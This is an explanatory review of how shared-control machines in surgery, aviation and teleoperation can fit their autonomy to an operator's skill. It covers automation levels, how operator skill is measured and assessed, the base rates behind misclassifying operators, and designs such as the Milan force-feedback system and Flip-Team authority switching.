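# Matching machine autonomy to operator skill in safety-critical work

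## What does it mean to fit a machine's autonomy to its operator's skill?

Fitting a machine's autonomy to its operator's skill means giving people different amounts of control over the same machine, depending on how well each person can do the task. The operator is the person who directs or supervises the machine, such as a surgeon, a pilot, a driver, a worker in a plant control room, or someone who hands a job to an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own). The designers of many machines instead built in one division of work between person and machine for everybody.

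A machine can help a skilled operator greatly with one part of a job and not at all with another, as a study of eye surgery shows. Retinal surgeons would like to place the tip of an instrument to within about 10 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), but their hands tremble by about 100. In *Impact of Robotic Assistance on Precision of Vitreoretinal Surgical Procedures* (Noda, Ida and colleagues, 2013), four ophthalmologists and five engineering students worked on a model eye, alternately by hand and through a robot that copied their movements at one fortieth of the size. By hand, the students missed their targets by 100 micrometres on average and the doctors by 70. With the robot, the students' error fell to 52, while the doctors' did not change. When they had to hold the tip still for a minute, the robot cut the largest drift from 184 to 13 micrometres for the students and from 91 to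 15 for the doctors.

Some kinds of machine help can get in the way of experienced operators. In *AssistDLO*, Güler, Manschitz and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people, 12 novices and 10 experienced operators, to untangle a knotted rope with two remote-controlled robot arms. The novices succeeded in 71% of trials without help and in 88% with a controller that guided the gripper only near the rope, so that it did not knock loose strands aside. The experienced operators succeeded in 33 of 40 trials both with and without that controller. Their successes fell to 29 of 40 with a cruder controller, which averaged the operator's command with the machine's own and gave the machine more weight as the hand came closer to the rope. A difference of four trials is weak evidence, but the drop is plausible because the cruder controller mixes the machine's commands into every movement of someone who already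 knows where to grasp.

The experts most liked a display that showed the rope in three dimensions without affecting control of the arms. That display did not improve the newcomers' success rate (67%). The gentler controller comes closest to a setting that suits everyone, although the experts preferred the display.

### Who has the last word

Authority is the right to decide or act, including the right to have the last word when person and machine disagree. In the rope experiment, neither had full authority. Engineers call it shared control when a machine and its operator act on the same motion or decision at once. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) points out that the designer has to decide how to mix the two commands, when the machine should help, and how authority should shift between machine and operator over time.

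Limits are the crudest way to divide authority between operator and machine. Surgical robots often have "virtual fixtures", which are paths or boundaries that exist only in software. *A Force-Feedback Methodology for Teleoperated Suturing Task in Robotic-Assisted Minimally Invasive Surgery* explains that when the surgeon steers towards a forbidden region, the controller can push back through the handle or cancel the command. Pushing back is a soft limit because the surgeon can push through the resistance, whereas cancelling the command is a hard limit that the surgeon cannot exceed in normal operation.

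The choice between a hard cap on force and a soft limit depends on the operator's skill. *Tool-tissue forces in surgery* pooled studies in which novices pressed on average 22.7% harder than experts, which is a reason to cap force. But in one study of repeat joint replacements, where the surgeon has to pull out old screws and implants, experts used twice the force of less experienced surgeons. A hard cap based on the less experienced surgeons' force might well have stopped the experts from doing the operation. A soft limit would let experts exceed it when necessary, but it would also let a trainee who misreads the resistance do the same.

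An override is an action by which a person or machine cancels or outranks the other's decision. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) treats human leadership as a central principle, with the person setting the goals, watching the machine and stepping in when it goes wrong, because automated systems often lack common sense. The machine may also outrank the person. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, proposed that military systems should be able to start certain safety responses without the crew's permission. The argument for human leadership depends on the person being able to tell when something has gone wrong. A novice with the same override button as an expert has less of the judgement needed to use it well.

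### Levels and stages of automation

The level of automation is how much of a task the machine does. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out a ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remote-controlled undersea vehicles, and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave it its best-known form in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At level 1 the human does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto before it acts. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting for approval or a veto. It always informs the human afterwards at level 7, does so only if asked at level 8, and does so only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores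 the human.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters more for matching autonomy to skill than its place in the middle of the scale suggests. At level 5 the machine acts only if the operator approves, whereas at level 6 it acts unless the operator objects in time. If an operator hesitates at level 6, as beginners do, the machine acts before the operator has decided anything.

A single number, however, doesn't show how autonomy varies within a task. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore divided a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting), each with its own level of automation. The American missile defence system THAAD, for example, automates the first three stages heavily and leaves the fourth under human control.

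A machine's mistakes also do more harm at some stages than at others. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report an experiment in which people chose targets in a simulated battle with an aid that was right either 80% or 60% of the time. When the aid only listed the relevant facts, its errors did not significantly reduce the accuracy of people's choices. When it recommended a choice, accuracy fell sharply if the recommendation was wrong, and the effect was stronger with the more reliable aid, presumably because people had got out of the habit of checking. They advise automating information heavily and high-risk decisions only moderately. The stage at which help is useful can also differ between people. In the rope experiment, the experts wanted help with seeing, while the newcomers gained most from help with moving.

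### Who changes the level

A machine's level of autonomy can change after it is designed. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a review of aviation research for the US Army, distinguishes three arrangements. Static automation keeps a fixed division of work, like an autopilot that the pilot can switch on or off but that never changes its own share. With adaptable automation, the operator chooses how much the machine does. With adaptive automation, the machine adjusts its own share of the work.

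An adaptive machine changes its own level of autonomy, while an adaptable one leaves that decision to the operator. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo expect that many operators, especially those proud of their manual skill, will not want a computer to decide when they may use that skill. They also note that adaptive machines are harder to predict, but adaptable ones give the operator another task.

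In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues tested whether controlling the automation adds to the operator's work. Participants in two experiments performed three flight-like tasks at once, one of which could switch between manual and automatic. In the first experiment, their brain signals controlled the switching. In the second, they pressed a button to get ten seconds of automation. Each participant had a partner who received the same schedule of switches but could not influence it. The people with the button did worse than their partners on one of the other tasks and reported a heavier workload. However, the brain-driven group and the button group differed only in reported workload. This is modest evidence against adaptable automation, and at least the first experiment used undergraduates, so it is not clear whether a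 practised pilot would find the button as burdensome.

A more serious objection to leaving the choice to operators, at least where skill is concerned, is that people judge their own performance poorly, so the beginners who most need help may turn it off. *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (2022) cites evidence that operators tend to be overconfident about their performance. In *Can you feel the force just right?*, a trial of surgical instruments whose handles vibrate when the user presses too hard, novices benefited in every task and experienced surgeons only in the advanced ones. However, how useful people thought the vibration was had no relation to how much it helped them.

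*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on people who direct robot swarms in emergencies, notes that operators of adaptive automation often cannot see why control has shifted or how the machine has interpreted readings from their bodies. Employers may also come to use those readings in decisions about promotion or fitness for the job.

### Passing states and lasting skill

Something has to tell an adaptive machine when to change. The literature usually lists five triggers, and each has a known weakness.

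- **Critical events.** A sudden attack, say, switches on all of an aircraft's defences. The trigger works only for events that planners foresaw, and it takes no account of how the operator is doing.
- **Measured performance.** The machine steps in when the operator's results fall below a threshold. Performance can take anything from tens of seconds to many minutes to measure, which may be too slow in a real mission.
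- **Operator models.** A model predicts when people are likely to struggle, and it makes the same prediction for everyone.
- **Physiological signals.** Heart rate, brain activity or eye movements respond quickly, but in 2007 Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo still saw no reliable demonstration that such measures suit rough field conditions.
- **Hybrids** of the other four.

Nearly all of this work is about the operator's current state. Vogl and colleagues define adaptive automation by the operator's current workload and the demands of the situation. The machine takes on more when the pilot is overloaded and hands work back when the pilot has too little to do. In one study that Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe, military air traffic controllers showed less strain when a decision aid came on only in heavy traffic than when it ran all the time. But a traffic threshold is the same for a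 controller in the first month on the job as for one in the twentieth year.

Workload can rise and fall within minutes, whereas skill takes months to build and does not decline because of one bad afternoon. A dip in performance may therefore come from an overloaded expert or from a beginner on an ordinary day. The expert needs some work taken away temporarily, while the beginner needs help until practice has made it unnecessary.

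Measured performance is the trigger closest to skill. In another experiment from the 2007 paper, people supervised several robotic vehicles, and the machine took over target recognition only for those who were noticing fewer than half of the changes on a map. They then noticed more changes than people who received the same help regardless of their performance. However, the threshold measured performance at only one point in a mission. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) describes a system that comes closer to tracking lasting skill. It steers alongside a learner driver and reduces its assistance as the learner's driving improves in training.

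### Four ways authority can follow skill

The oldest way to match autonomy to skill is to check the operator's credential before use. A licence or certificate stands in for a direct measurement of skill, and one check can serve for years, but it is a coarse measure. The four ophthalmologists in the eye-surgery experiment were all qualified, yet the one retina specialist touched the model retina by hand with a force of about 11 millinewtons, while the other three used 20 to 25.

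A second way is to tie settings to a role or an account, so that a supervisor's login opens functions that a trainee's does not. The machine only checks the login. Whoever assigned the role made the judgement of skill, perhaps long ago and for administrative reasons.

The third is a live skill estimate, in which a program judges the operator from the work itself. *Fine Wrist Control as a Marker of Surgical Teleoperation Expertise* (2026) found a difference that such a program could measure. Experts and novices at a surgical robot moved their shoulders and elbows in much the same way, but the experts had far better control of the wrist in difficult movements. Unlike a certificate, a live estimate can show that a certified operator is out of practice. But the program has little evidence in the first minutes with a new operator, and an easy task may not separate experts from novices at all.

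The last way is to design the machine for an assumed operator with a certain skill and reaction time, without estimating the skill of the person using it. The designers make a single judgement about skill, in advance, for everyone who will ever use the machine. The four ways overlap in practice. For instance, a cockpit is open only to licensed pilots, and its designers also assumed that a licensed pilot would react in a certain way.

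### Two errors, and what skill is not

Any of these arrangements can overestimate the operator, and so hand over authority that the person cannot use safely, or underestimate the operator, and so withhold authority or interfere with someone who was doing well. Making one error rarer usually makes the other more common. If p is the probability that the operator is skilled, and each error has a cost, then granting the extra authority is worthwhile when

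p > cost of overestimating / (cost of overestimating + cost of underestimating).

If wrongly trusting a novice does nine times as much damage as wrongly restricting an expert, the machine should hand over control only when the estimated probability that the operator is an expert is above 90%.

The harm from misjudging an operator's skill depends partly on the machine's design, though. In the rope experiment, leaving newcomers without help lowered their success rate by about 17 percentage points. The gentler controller did not lower experts' success rate, while the cruder one lowered it by 10 points. A machine that helps without getting in the way can therefore underestimate people fairly often without doing much harm.

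Skill is also easily confused with things that tend to accompany it, especially experience. Marinho, Koyama and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of (Shared) Autonomy in Robot‐Assisted Vitreoretinal Surgery Using a Surgical Model*, recruited six eye surgeons, each with more than ten years of experience in retinal surgery, and had them place a needle on targets in a model eye. By hand, their typical errors ranged from 90 to 240 micrometres. With a robot that held the light while the surgeon steered the needle, five of the six became more accurate, and the one who had been best by hand did slightly worse. The sample is tiny and the statistical evidence is weak, but a rule based on years of practice would have put all six in the same class. The rope study also classified its "experts" by earlier experience with remote control, so its results are strictly about experience.

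Identity and good intent are even less closely related to skill. A password or fingerprint can establish who someone is, but not how well they work. Skill also does not reveal what a person intends to do with the machine, so a live estimate based only on steady hands would give a capable saboteur more freedom than a well-meaning beginner. A professional licence names a person, records some training and may imply good standing. Combining these is convenient, but it also makes it easy to treat the licence as proof of something nobody checked.

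## How is an operator's skill measured?

Assessors infer skill from things they can record, such as a licence, a video of an operation or the path of a hand, because no instrument can measure it directly. A measure has construct validity if its scores behave as skill should, for example by being higher for experts than for beginners. It has predictive validity if its scores forecast results that matter, such as complications after surgery. Researchers have shown construct validity for many measures and predictive validity for only a few.

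### Credentials, hours and recent practice

The least direct measure is an operator's record, such as a licence, a total of hours or operations, or the date of the last one. A record takes seconds to check but may reveal little about how well someone works. *Decoding surgical skill*, a study of gallbladder operations, found no correlation between information about the surgeons and their skill. Categories of experience can also be broad. Urade, Yamasaki and colleagues (2024) recruited 11 "robotic surgeons" in Japan for *Assessment of first-touch skills in robotic surgical training using hi-Sim*, and their experience ranged from 1 to 200 robotic operations.

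Recent practice seems a better guide to skill. In *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy*, Wang, Wilder and colleagues (2024) had surgeons rate videos of ten colleagues removing kidney tumours with a robot. Surgeons rated one point higher on a five-point scale did, on average, about 11 more of these operations a year. Practice may have improved their skill, or good surgeons may attract more patients.

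Skill also fades without practice, and a licence doesn't reflect this loss. Aviation therefore has rules requiring recent practice. In the United States, for instance, pilots may carry passengers only if they have made three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days. Meeting this requirement shows that a pilot has practised, but not how well. The rule also covers only take-offs and landings, so a pilot who lands by hand every week may not have dealt with an engine failure for years. Ratings and test scores go out of date too, so a machine that relies on them should account for how old they are.

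### Ratings by observers

An observer can judge the work itself. In surgery, the best-known method is OSATS (Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills), in which a trained rater scores several aspects of an operation, usually from 1 to 5. The version in *Video Grading of Pancreatic Anastomoses During Robotic Pancreatoduodenectomy*, a study of robotic pancreas surgery, has six items: gentleness, time and motion, instrument handling, flow of the operation, tissue exposure and a summary score. Written descriptions define the scores. In *Development and application of quality assurance methods for interventions*, for example, a 3 for respect for tissue means careful handling that occasionally causes accidental damage. GEARS (Global Evaluative Assessment of Robotic Skills) is a similar scale for robotic surgery that covers depth perception, use of both hands, efficiency, sensitivity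 to force, control of the robot and how much prompting the surgeon needs.

In an aviation check flight, an examiner watches a pilot fly set manoeuvres and handle simulated failures, often in a simulator, and decides whether the performance meets the standard. Pilots know when the check is coming and roughly what it will contain, so a pass shows what they can do when prepared, which may differ from what they do on an ordinary flight.

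Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues (2013), in *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery*, gave early evidence that skill ratings can predict patient outcomes. Twenty weight-loss surgeons in Michigan each submitted one video of a keyhole gastric bypass. At least ten other surgeons, who did not know who was operating, rated each video, and the average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8. The researchers compared the ratings with the records of 10,343 patients, adjusting for each patient's risk. Complications followed 14.5% of operations by surgeons rated in the bottom quarter and 5.2% of those by surgeons in the top quarter. Death rates for the bottom and top quarters were 0.26% and 0.05%, and operations took 137 and 98 minutes.

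All twenty were practising surgeons, so all would have passed a licence check. But each quarter had only five surgeons, so one or two unusual people could have shifted the averages. The surgeons also chose their own videos. A letter in the same journal, also titled *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2014), warned that the result might not hold for other kinds of surgery, because bypass technique is fairly standard.

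Later studies have had mixed results. In the kidney study, each extra point of rated skill was associated with a readmission rate 5.7 percentage points lower and a rate of cancer at the edge of the removed tissue 8.2 points lower. *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures* summarises a study by Mackenzie of bowel surgery, in which 25% of patients had complications if their surgeon's videos failed the assessment, compared with 8.7% if they passed. But for sleeve gastrectomy, another weight-loss operation, *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy* found no significant effect of ratings on overall complications, although the top-rated surgeons had fewer haemorrhages, obstructions and reoperations. *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery* (Scally, Varban and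 colleagues, 2016) found that ratings of bypass surgeons did not predict how much weight their patients had lost after a year. When ratings of technique predict outcomes at all, they seem to predict technical mishaps more than the long-term success of the treatment.

Good ratings also take a lot of experts' time. One grader in the pancreas study trained for ten days in scoring alone. *Objective technical skills assessment in laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Mainwaring, Guidozzi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 60 studies of skill assessment in gallbladder surgery, 41 of them on ratings by observers. Many did not mention training for the raters, and agreement between raters varied. None of the 60 tested whether scores predicted patients' outcomes, and the reviewers concluded that no tool, human or automatic, was ready for credentialing.

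### Skill belongs to a task

A rating describes performance on one task and may not carry over even to a similar one. In *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery*, Varban, Greenberg and colleagues (2016) compared ratings of twenty surgeons' gastric bypasses with the same surgeons' complication rates in sleeve gastrectomy. The rates were 5.7% for the top-rated quarter of surgeons, 6.4% for the middle half and 5.5% for the bottom quarter. Varban and colleagues suggest that each procedure may need its own assessment. Another possible explanation is that skill makes less difference in sleeve gastrectomy, since even ratings of that operation do not predict its overall complications.

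Urade and colleagues tested the transfer of skill more directly. Besides the robotic surgeons, they recruited 13 experienced keyhole (laparoscopic) surgeons and 15 medical students, none of whom had used a surgical robot. After a tutorial and 15 minutes of practice, everyone did the same tasks on a simulator of hinotori, a Japanese surgical robot. One task was to control the camera and the clutch, which disconnects the handles from the instruments while the surgeon repositions the hands. The median score on this task was 93.1% for the robotic surgeons, 89.1% for the students and 49.7% for the laparoscopic surgeons.

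That gap calls for some caution. Urade and colleagues report that the robotic surgeons did significantly better than each of the other groups, but not that the students did significantly better than the laparoscopic surgeons. The simulator's scoring formula is also confidential, so outsiders cannot tell why the laparoscopic surgeons lost so many points. The students did score significantly higher than the laparoscopic surgeons, by 95.0% to 85.2%, in a task with foot pedals that send current through tissue. The laparoscopic surgeons' earlier experience helped with stitching, though not with the machine's controls. When everyone stitched a wound in a model with the real robot, the laparoscopic surgeons took 666 seconds, the students 1,095 and the robotic surgeons 368.

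*Transfer of open and laparoscopic skills to robotic surgery* (Chahal, Aydın and colleagues, 2022) found similarly mixed results in 29 small studies. One study compared the first 100 robotic rectal cancer operations of two surgeons. The surgeon who had already done more than 300 keyhole bowel operations took longer on average than the one who had done fewer than 30 (344 minutes against 273), but the experienced surgeon's patients went home four days earlier. Because a senior specialist may be an expert at the operation but a beginner at the console, whoever decides how much control to give someone has to ask about the particular task and the particular machine.

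### Motion and force

Sensors avoid the cost of a human rater by recording how far, how fast and how smoothly the hands or instruments move, and sometimes how hard they press. In *Fine Wrist Control as a Marker of Surgical Teleoperation Expertise*, 27 novices with no medical experience and 9 surgeons with more than 250 hours of robotic surgery used a surgical robot to move small cylinders from peg to peg. When they had to turn the cylinder over, the novices' wrists bent through an average range of 46.8 degrees and the experts' through 33.3. When they only had to move it straight across, the ranges were 10.1 and 10.6 degrees, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

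A program that estimated skill from wrist bending alone could not have done so until the operator attempted a difficult movement, which is when a novice most needs help. The results are preliminary, and a difference between group averages does not show how often such a program would misclassify an individual.

Force can also be a misleading measure of skill. In the joint-replacement study, the experts pressed harder than their juniors, so a program that treated a lighter touch as a sign of skill would have rated the experts lower.

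Mainwaring and colleagues found only six studies of motion in gallbladder surgery and judged the quality of all six doubtful or inadequate. Some of the systems could distinguish experts from beginners, but none measured knowledge of anatomy, decision-making or the ability to notice an error. These omissions matter because a surgeon can make smooth, efficient movements and still cut the wrong duct.

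### Machine-learning classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled recordings to sort people into classes, such as novice and expert. Some systems give a running score instead. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* (Hanna, Gad and colleagues, 2026) describes one for simulated surgery that computes a value between −1 (novice) and 1 (expert) every fifth of a second. That is fast enough for a machine to adjust its help during the work, but the meaning of the score depends on the labels used to train the system.

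Much of the research uses one small collection of recordings, JIGSAWS, in which eight surgeons stitch, tie knots and pass needles with a surgical robot. JIGSAWS assigns skill classes by the hours each surgeon reported spending on the robot. A classifier that reproduces these classes perfectly therefore estimates experience, which an employer could look up.

Results on JIGSAWS also show why researchers must test a classifier on people it was not trained on. In *Video-based Surgical Skill Assessment Using Dynamics-and-Uncertainty-Aware Tree-based Gaussian Process Classifier*, Rezaei, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested 12 versions of a video classifier in two ways. They first held back one trial from every surgeon and trained on the rest, and all 12 versions classified every held-back trial correctly. They then held back all of one surgeon's trials, trained on the other seven surgeons, and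 repeated this for each surgeon. Accuracy fell to between 75% and 97%.

The perfect scores are weak evidence that a program can measure skill, because each surgeon has the same label in every recording. If surgeon B is always labelled a novice, a program can learn to recognise B's tempo or way of handling the needle, and then label new recordings of B correctly without having learned anything about skill. This method fails for surgeons who weren't in the training recordings, and a machine in real use will constantly have to assess such surgeons.

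Even the stricter test involves only eight surgeons. Many of the versions scored 87.5% or 75%, as would be expected if they completely misjudged one or two of them. Rezaei and colleagues also reached 89.2% on videos of cataract surgery, but the same surgeons could appear in both the training and test videos, and they make no claim about new surgeons.

Hu, Ranne and colleagues (2026), in *Model selection and real-time skill assessment for suturing in robotic surgery*, predicted OSATS scores rather than classes, using stretches of video and motion data less than two seconds long. The models that used video reached average correlations with the human ratings of above 0.8 for surgeons already in the training data and above 0.6 for new surgeons, where 1 would be perfect agreement on the ranking. A single heart surgeon gave all the ratings and rated only whole trials. The researchers therefore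 gave each stretch its trial's score, so a clumsy moment in a good performance counted as good.

The wider literature has similar gaps. Khalifa, Tahhan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated and Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Derived Performance Assessment in Surgical Simulation*, reviewed 29 studies and found that they reported validity and reliability inconsistently. Only 20% of the studies covered in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastrointestinal Surgery* tested their systems on outside data, and skill assessment was among the least validated areas. *SurgSkill-Bench* (2026), a pilot benchmark that combines videos, scores and raters' written comments, is one response to the lack of standard datasets and tests.

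Only three of the 13 AI systems in the gallbladder review ran during live operations. All three checked whether the surgeon had clearly exposed the structures that must be visible before cutting. They assessed the state of the operation rather than the surgeon. This may be a better basis for deciding when a machine should step in, because it doesn't require estimating anyone's skill.

### When most operators are skilled

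When few operators are novices, most of those a machine restricts can be skilled, even if the test it relies on is accurate. Suppose a test correctly classifies 94% of novices and 94% of skilled operators, and 5% of operators are novices. Among 1,000 operators, the test would flag 47 of the 50 novices and wrongly flag 57 of the 950 skilled operators. If the machine restricts everyone the test flags, 57 of the 104 restricted operators (55%) are skilled.

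In general, if a is the test's accuracy and b is the proportion of novices, then

share of flagged operators who are novices = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)).

Here that is 0.047 / 0.104, or about 45%. In a laboratory study with equal numbers of novices and experts, the same test would give 94%. Accuracy in such a study is therefore a poor predictor of how the test will perform in a workplace where nearly everyone is competent.

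Restricting the flagged operators may still be the right policy. It prevents 47 cases of trusting a novice but wrongly restricts 57 experts, so it is worthwhile if trusting a novice does more than about 1.2 times as much damage as restricting an expert (57 divided by 47). In dangerous work it usually does. But most of the people who complain about the restriction will be right, which is a reason to keep it mild and offer a quick appeal. A second test would cut the number of wrongly restricted experts to about 3 if its errors were independent of the first test's, but they probably would not be, because an expert with an unusual style is likely to fail both.

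### Patient and accident outcomes

Outcomes are often a poor measure of one person's skill, partly because serious harm is rare. At the death rates in the Michigan study, a surgeon in the bottom quarter would lose one patient in about 385 operations and a surgeon in the top quarter one in 2,000, so either could easily go a year without a death. A difference shows up sooner in complications, with about 15 expected in 100 operations for the bottom quarter and 5 for the top, though counts this small still vary considerably by chance.

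*Computer Assisted Objective Assessment of Micro-Neurosurgical Skills From Intraoperative Videos* notes that outcomes also depend heavily on the procedure and the patient. In the kidney study, surgeons with higher skill ratings were more likely to clamp off the kidney's blood supply for over 30 minutes, which is normally a bad sign. The rate of these long clampings was 9.4 percentage points higher for each extra point of skill. Wang and colleagues suggest that the best surgeons receive the hardest cases. If a machine had used clamping time to decide which surgeons to restrict, it would have restricted the wrong ones. Accident records have similar weaknesses, and some systems, such as Tesla's Safety Score for drivers, use signs of risk like hard braking instead.

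Automation also makes skill harder to measure, because the operator and the machine produce the outcome together. In the eye-surgery experiment, the engineering students were more accurate with the robot's help than the doctors were by hand, so a program that estimated skill from those results would have rated the students as better surgeons. Measuring unaided skill requires switching the help off from time to time, preferably on a simulator. Working unaided also gives operators the practice that keeps their skill from fading.

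## How does a control system turn a skill estimate into a share of control?

Designers choose the rule that converts a skill estimate into a share of control. The simplest rule is a switch that gives the operator full control above a certain score. Other systems gradually reduce their help as the score rises, or mix a novice's commands with an expert's in proportions that depend on the novice's skill.

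### From movement to force

A system built in 2018 at the Politecnico di Milano in Italy shows every step from measurement to control. The operator moved a handle, and a robot arm copied the movements at a third of their size. The operator watched a camera image with a path drawn over it and traced that path with a tool on a block of silicone. Motors in the handle could push the operator's hand with a force that depended on the operator's estimated skill.

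The Milan team first needed examples of skilled and unskilled work. Seven engineering students with little or no experience of the equipment traced a path 12 times a day. The team had planned five days of training but extended it to seven because the students were still improving. The team then labelled the first day's runs "novice" and the last day's "skilled". Seven of the nine recorded measures differed significantly between the two days. The team dropped the other two, average speed and the number of times the operator used a foot switch to disconnect the handle from the arm.

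The program used these seven measures to judge four competences separately, and each competence controlled one kind of help. Forces are in newtons (N), each roughly the weight of a small apple.

| Competence | Measures | Help | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Typical distance from the path, duration | A push towards the path | 3 N |
| Consistency | Largest distance from the path, top speed | Drag that damps sudden movements | 1 N |
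| Quality of the line | Number of breaks in contact with the silicone | A push outwards when the tool goes too deep | 2 N |
| Use of the handle | Time at the edge of its reach, total movement | A warning and automatic recentring | On or off |

For each competence, a logistic classifier estimated the probability that the operator was skilled. Such a classifier multiplies each measure by a weight learned from the training runs, adds the results to get a total z, and converts the total into a probability:

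P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88. The program then set the strength of each force:

force = (1 − P) × maximum force.

An operator with a 0.7 probability of being skilled in accuracy would get a guiding force of (1 − 0.7) × 3 N = 0.9 N. If the same person's probability for consistency were 0.2, the drag would be 0.8 N of a possible 1 N. A single score for both skills would not show this difference. The help with the handle could not vary in strength, so the program turned it on when the probability was 0.5 or lower.

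All three forces were soft limits that the operator could always override, because a hand can easily overcome 3 N. The guiding force also acted only while the operator was moving the tool, so it never pulled a still hand along the path. The skill estimate set only how much the machine resisted.

### What the Milan test found

The team tested 18 people, six of the original trainees and 12 new novices, on two new paths. Everyone traced each path three times without help, and the program averaged the three estimates of their skill. The trainees and half of the novices then traced each path three more times with help based on their own scores. The other novices continued without help, to show how much people improved through practice alone.

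A fifth classifier, which controlled none of the help, labelled each person "skilled" or "novice". It was right in 34 of 36 cases (18 people on two paths). Both errors were on the easier path and rated a novice as skilled, which is more dangerous than the reverse. The result slightly overstates the classifier's accuracy, because it had learned from the six trained operators' own runs. For the other 12 people, all novices, it was right in 22 of 24 cases. The evidence on unfamiliar skilled operators comes from an earlier check, in which the team held back each trainee's runs in turn and the classifier labelled 97% of runs correctly.

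On the easier path, the assisted novices' median tracking error fell from 2.5 to 1.2 mm, about the same as the trained operators' error. On the harder path, it fell from 3.0 to 1.3 mm. The trained operators' error did not change significantly on either path. The unassisted novices also improved on the easier path, from 3.2 to 2.5 mm. That change was not statistically significant, but practice may still explain part of the assisted group's gain. Similarly, *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025), a review of surgical robots, mentions a study in which less experienced surgeons benefited more from autonomous systems than experienced ones did.

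However, the experiment doesn't show that matching help to the operator's skill was better than giving everybody full help, because no group received full help regardless of skill. The team conceded that full help might have improved performance as much or more. They argued for adapting the help because skilled people dislike interference, and they showed that the motors had pushed skilled operators less, though that result follows almost automatically from the formula.

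Tracing a line is also a simple task, and no surgeons took part. The team expected that a program would need to split a more complex job, such as stitching, into steps before it could judge skill.

### Two people at the controls

The Milan program compared operators with stored examples. Shahbazi, Atashzar and colleagues (2014), in *An expertise-oriented training framework for robotics-assisted surgery*, instead described a system that rates a trainee against an expert in real time while both control the same surgical robot. The system uses that rating to decide how strongly to guide the trainee's hand, whether the trainee should feel the force between instrument and tissue, and how much authority the trainee should have.

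It does this with fuzzy logic, a method that allows a statement such as "the trainee is proficient" to be partly true. Authority can therefore grow smoothly instead of jumping when the trainee passes a fixed score. Engineers usually express the division as a dominance factor α between 0 and 1:

robot's movement = α × trainee's movement + (1 − α) × expert's movement.

If α is 0.3 and the trainee moves 10 mm to the right while the expert holds still, the instrument moves 3 mm. At α = 1 the trainee operates alone.

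The Milan method's examples came from one task and might not suit another. An expert at the second console avoids this weakness by providing a standard for whatever task is under way. But this takes up the expert's time, and a trainee who chose a different but equally safe route might look unskilled.

Changing α during the work can also make the robot unstable. Each person feels forces that depend partly on the other's movements, and if the signals arrive late, the corrections can build on each other until the instruments shake. Shahbazi and colleagues therefore worked out a condition that guarantees stability when the delay is constant. Shahbazi later built a version of the system on the da Vinci surgical robot. *Expert-in-the-Loop Multilateral Telerobotics for Haptics-Enabled Motor Function and Skills Development*, the thesis describing that version, proposes using it to study how people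 learn and cites conflicting results from earlier studies on whether physical guidance from an expert helps.

Other dual-console designs differ in whether a program or the trainer sets the trainee's authority. In *A Dual-User Teleoperation System with Adaptive Authority Adjustment for Haptic Training* (Liu, Lelevé and colleagues, 2016), a program sets it by comparing the trainee's performance with a virtual boundary, and an overruling function covers special cases. In *Control of Dual-User Haptic Training System with Online Authority Adjustment* (Motaharifar, Taghirad and colleagues, 2020), the trainer can pass authority to the trainee or take it back at any moment.

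The da Vinci's own dual console also relies on a person's judgement. The lead surgeon can give a trainee control of the whole robot, or of two arms while keeping the third. A surgeon can consider things that motion data do not show, such as an artery just ahead, but must be paying attention when the trainee gets into trouble.

### Switching instead of mixing

A machine can also hold full control and hand it over completely when a person would do better. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) proposed such a design, Flip-Team, in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*. It estimates how likely the operator is to override the machine when an override would be useful, rather than how skilled the operator is. This probability is high for an alert operator and low for one who is tired or trusts the machine too much.

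Suppose the machine is in control, and the loss over the rest of the task would be Δ lower if the human had control instead. An attempt to override the machine requires effort h from the operator and succeeds with probability p. The expected gain is pΔ − h, so an override is worthwhile when Δ is greater than h/p.

The machine could also ask the operator to take over. The handover is then certain, but the request adds a cost, a. The extra certainty is worth (1 − p)Δ, so a request is better than relying on an unprompted override when Δ is greater than a/(1 − p). Waiting for the operator to act is therefore best only when Δ lies between h/p and a/(1 − p), and that range exists only if

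p ≥ h / (h + a).

With h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, the threshold is 0.6. If the probability that the operator will step in is below 0.6, the machine shouldn't rely on an override, and Banik and Hovakimyan suggest alerting the operator.

Flip-Team was tested on a simulated drone that had to descend to a set height in three seconds. Its total cost, which included errors and the effort of switching, averaged 40.5 over 1,000 simulated flights. That was 6% lower than when the human always had control (43.2) and 11% lower than when the machine did (45.6). A simpler rule, which called in the human whenever the drone strayed too far from its target, averaged 55.3, worse than never switching. Poor performance is a sign of a problem, but it doesn't show that the operator is ready to take over or that the benefit of switching outweighs the effort.

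No people took part, however. The "human" was a second control program, and Flip-Team knew its probability of intervening in advance.

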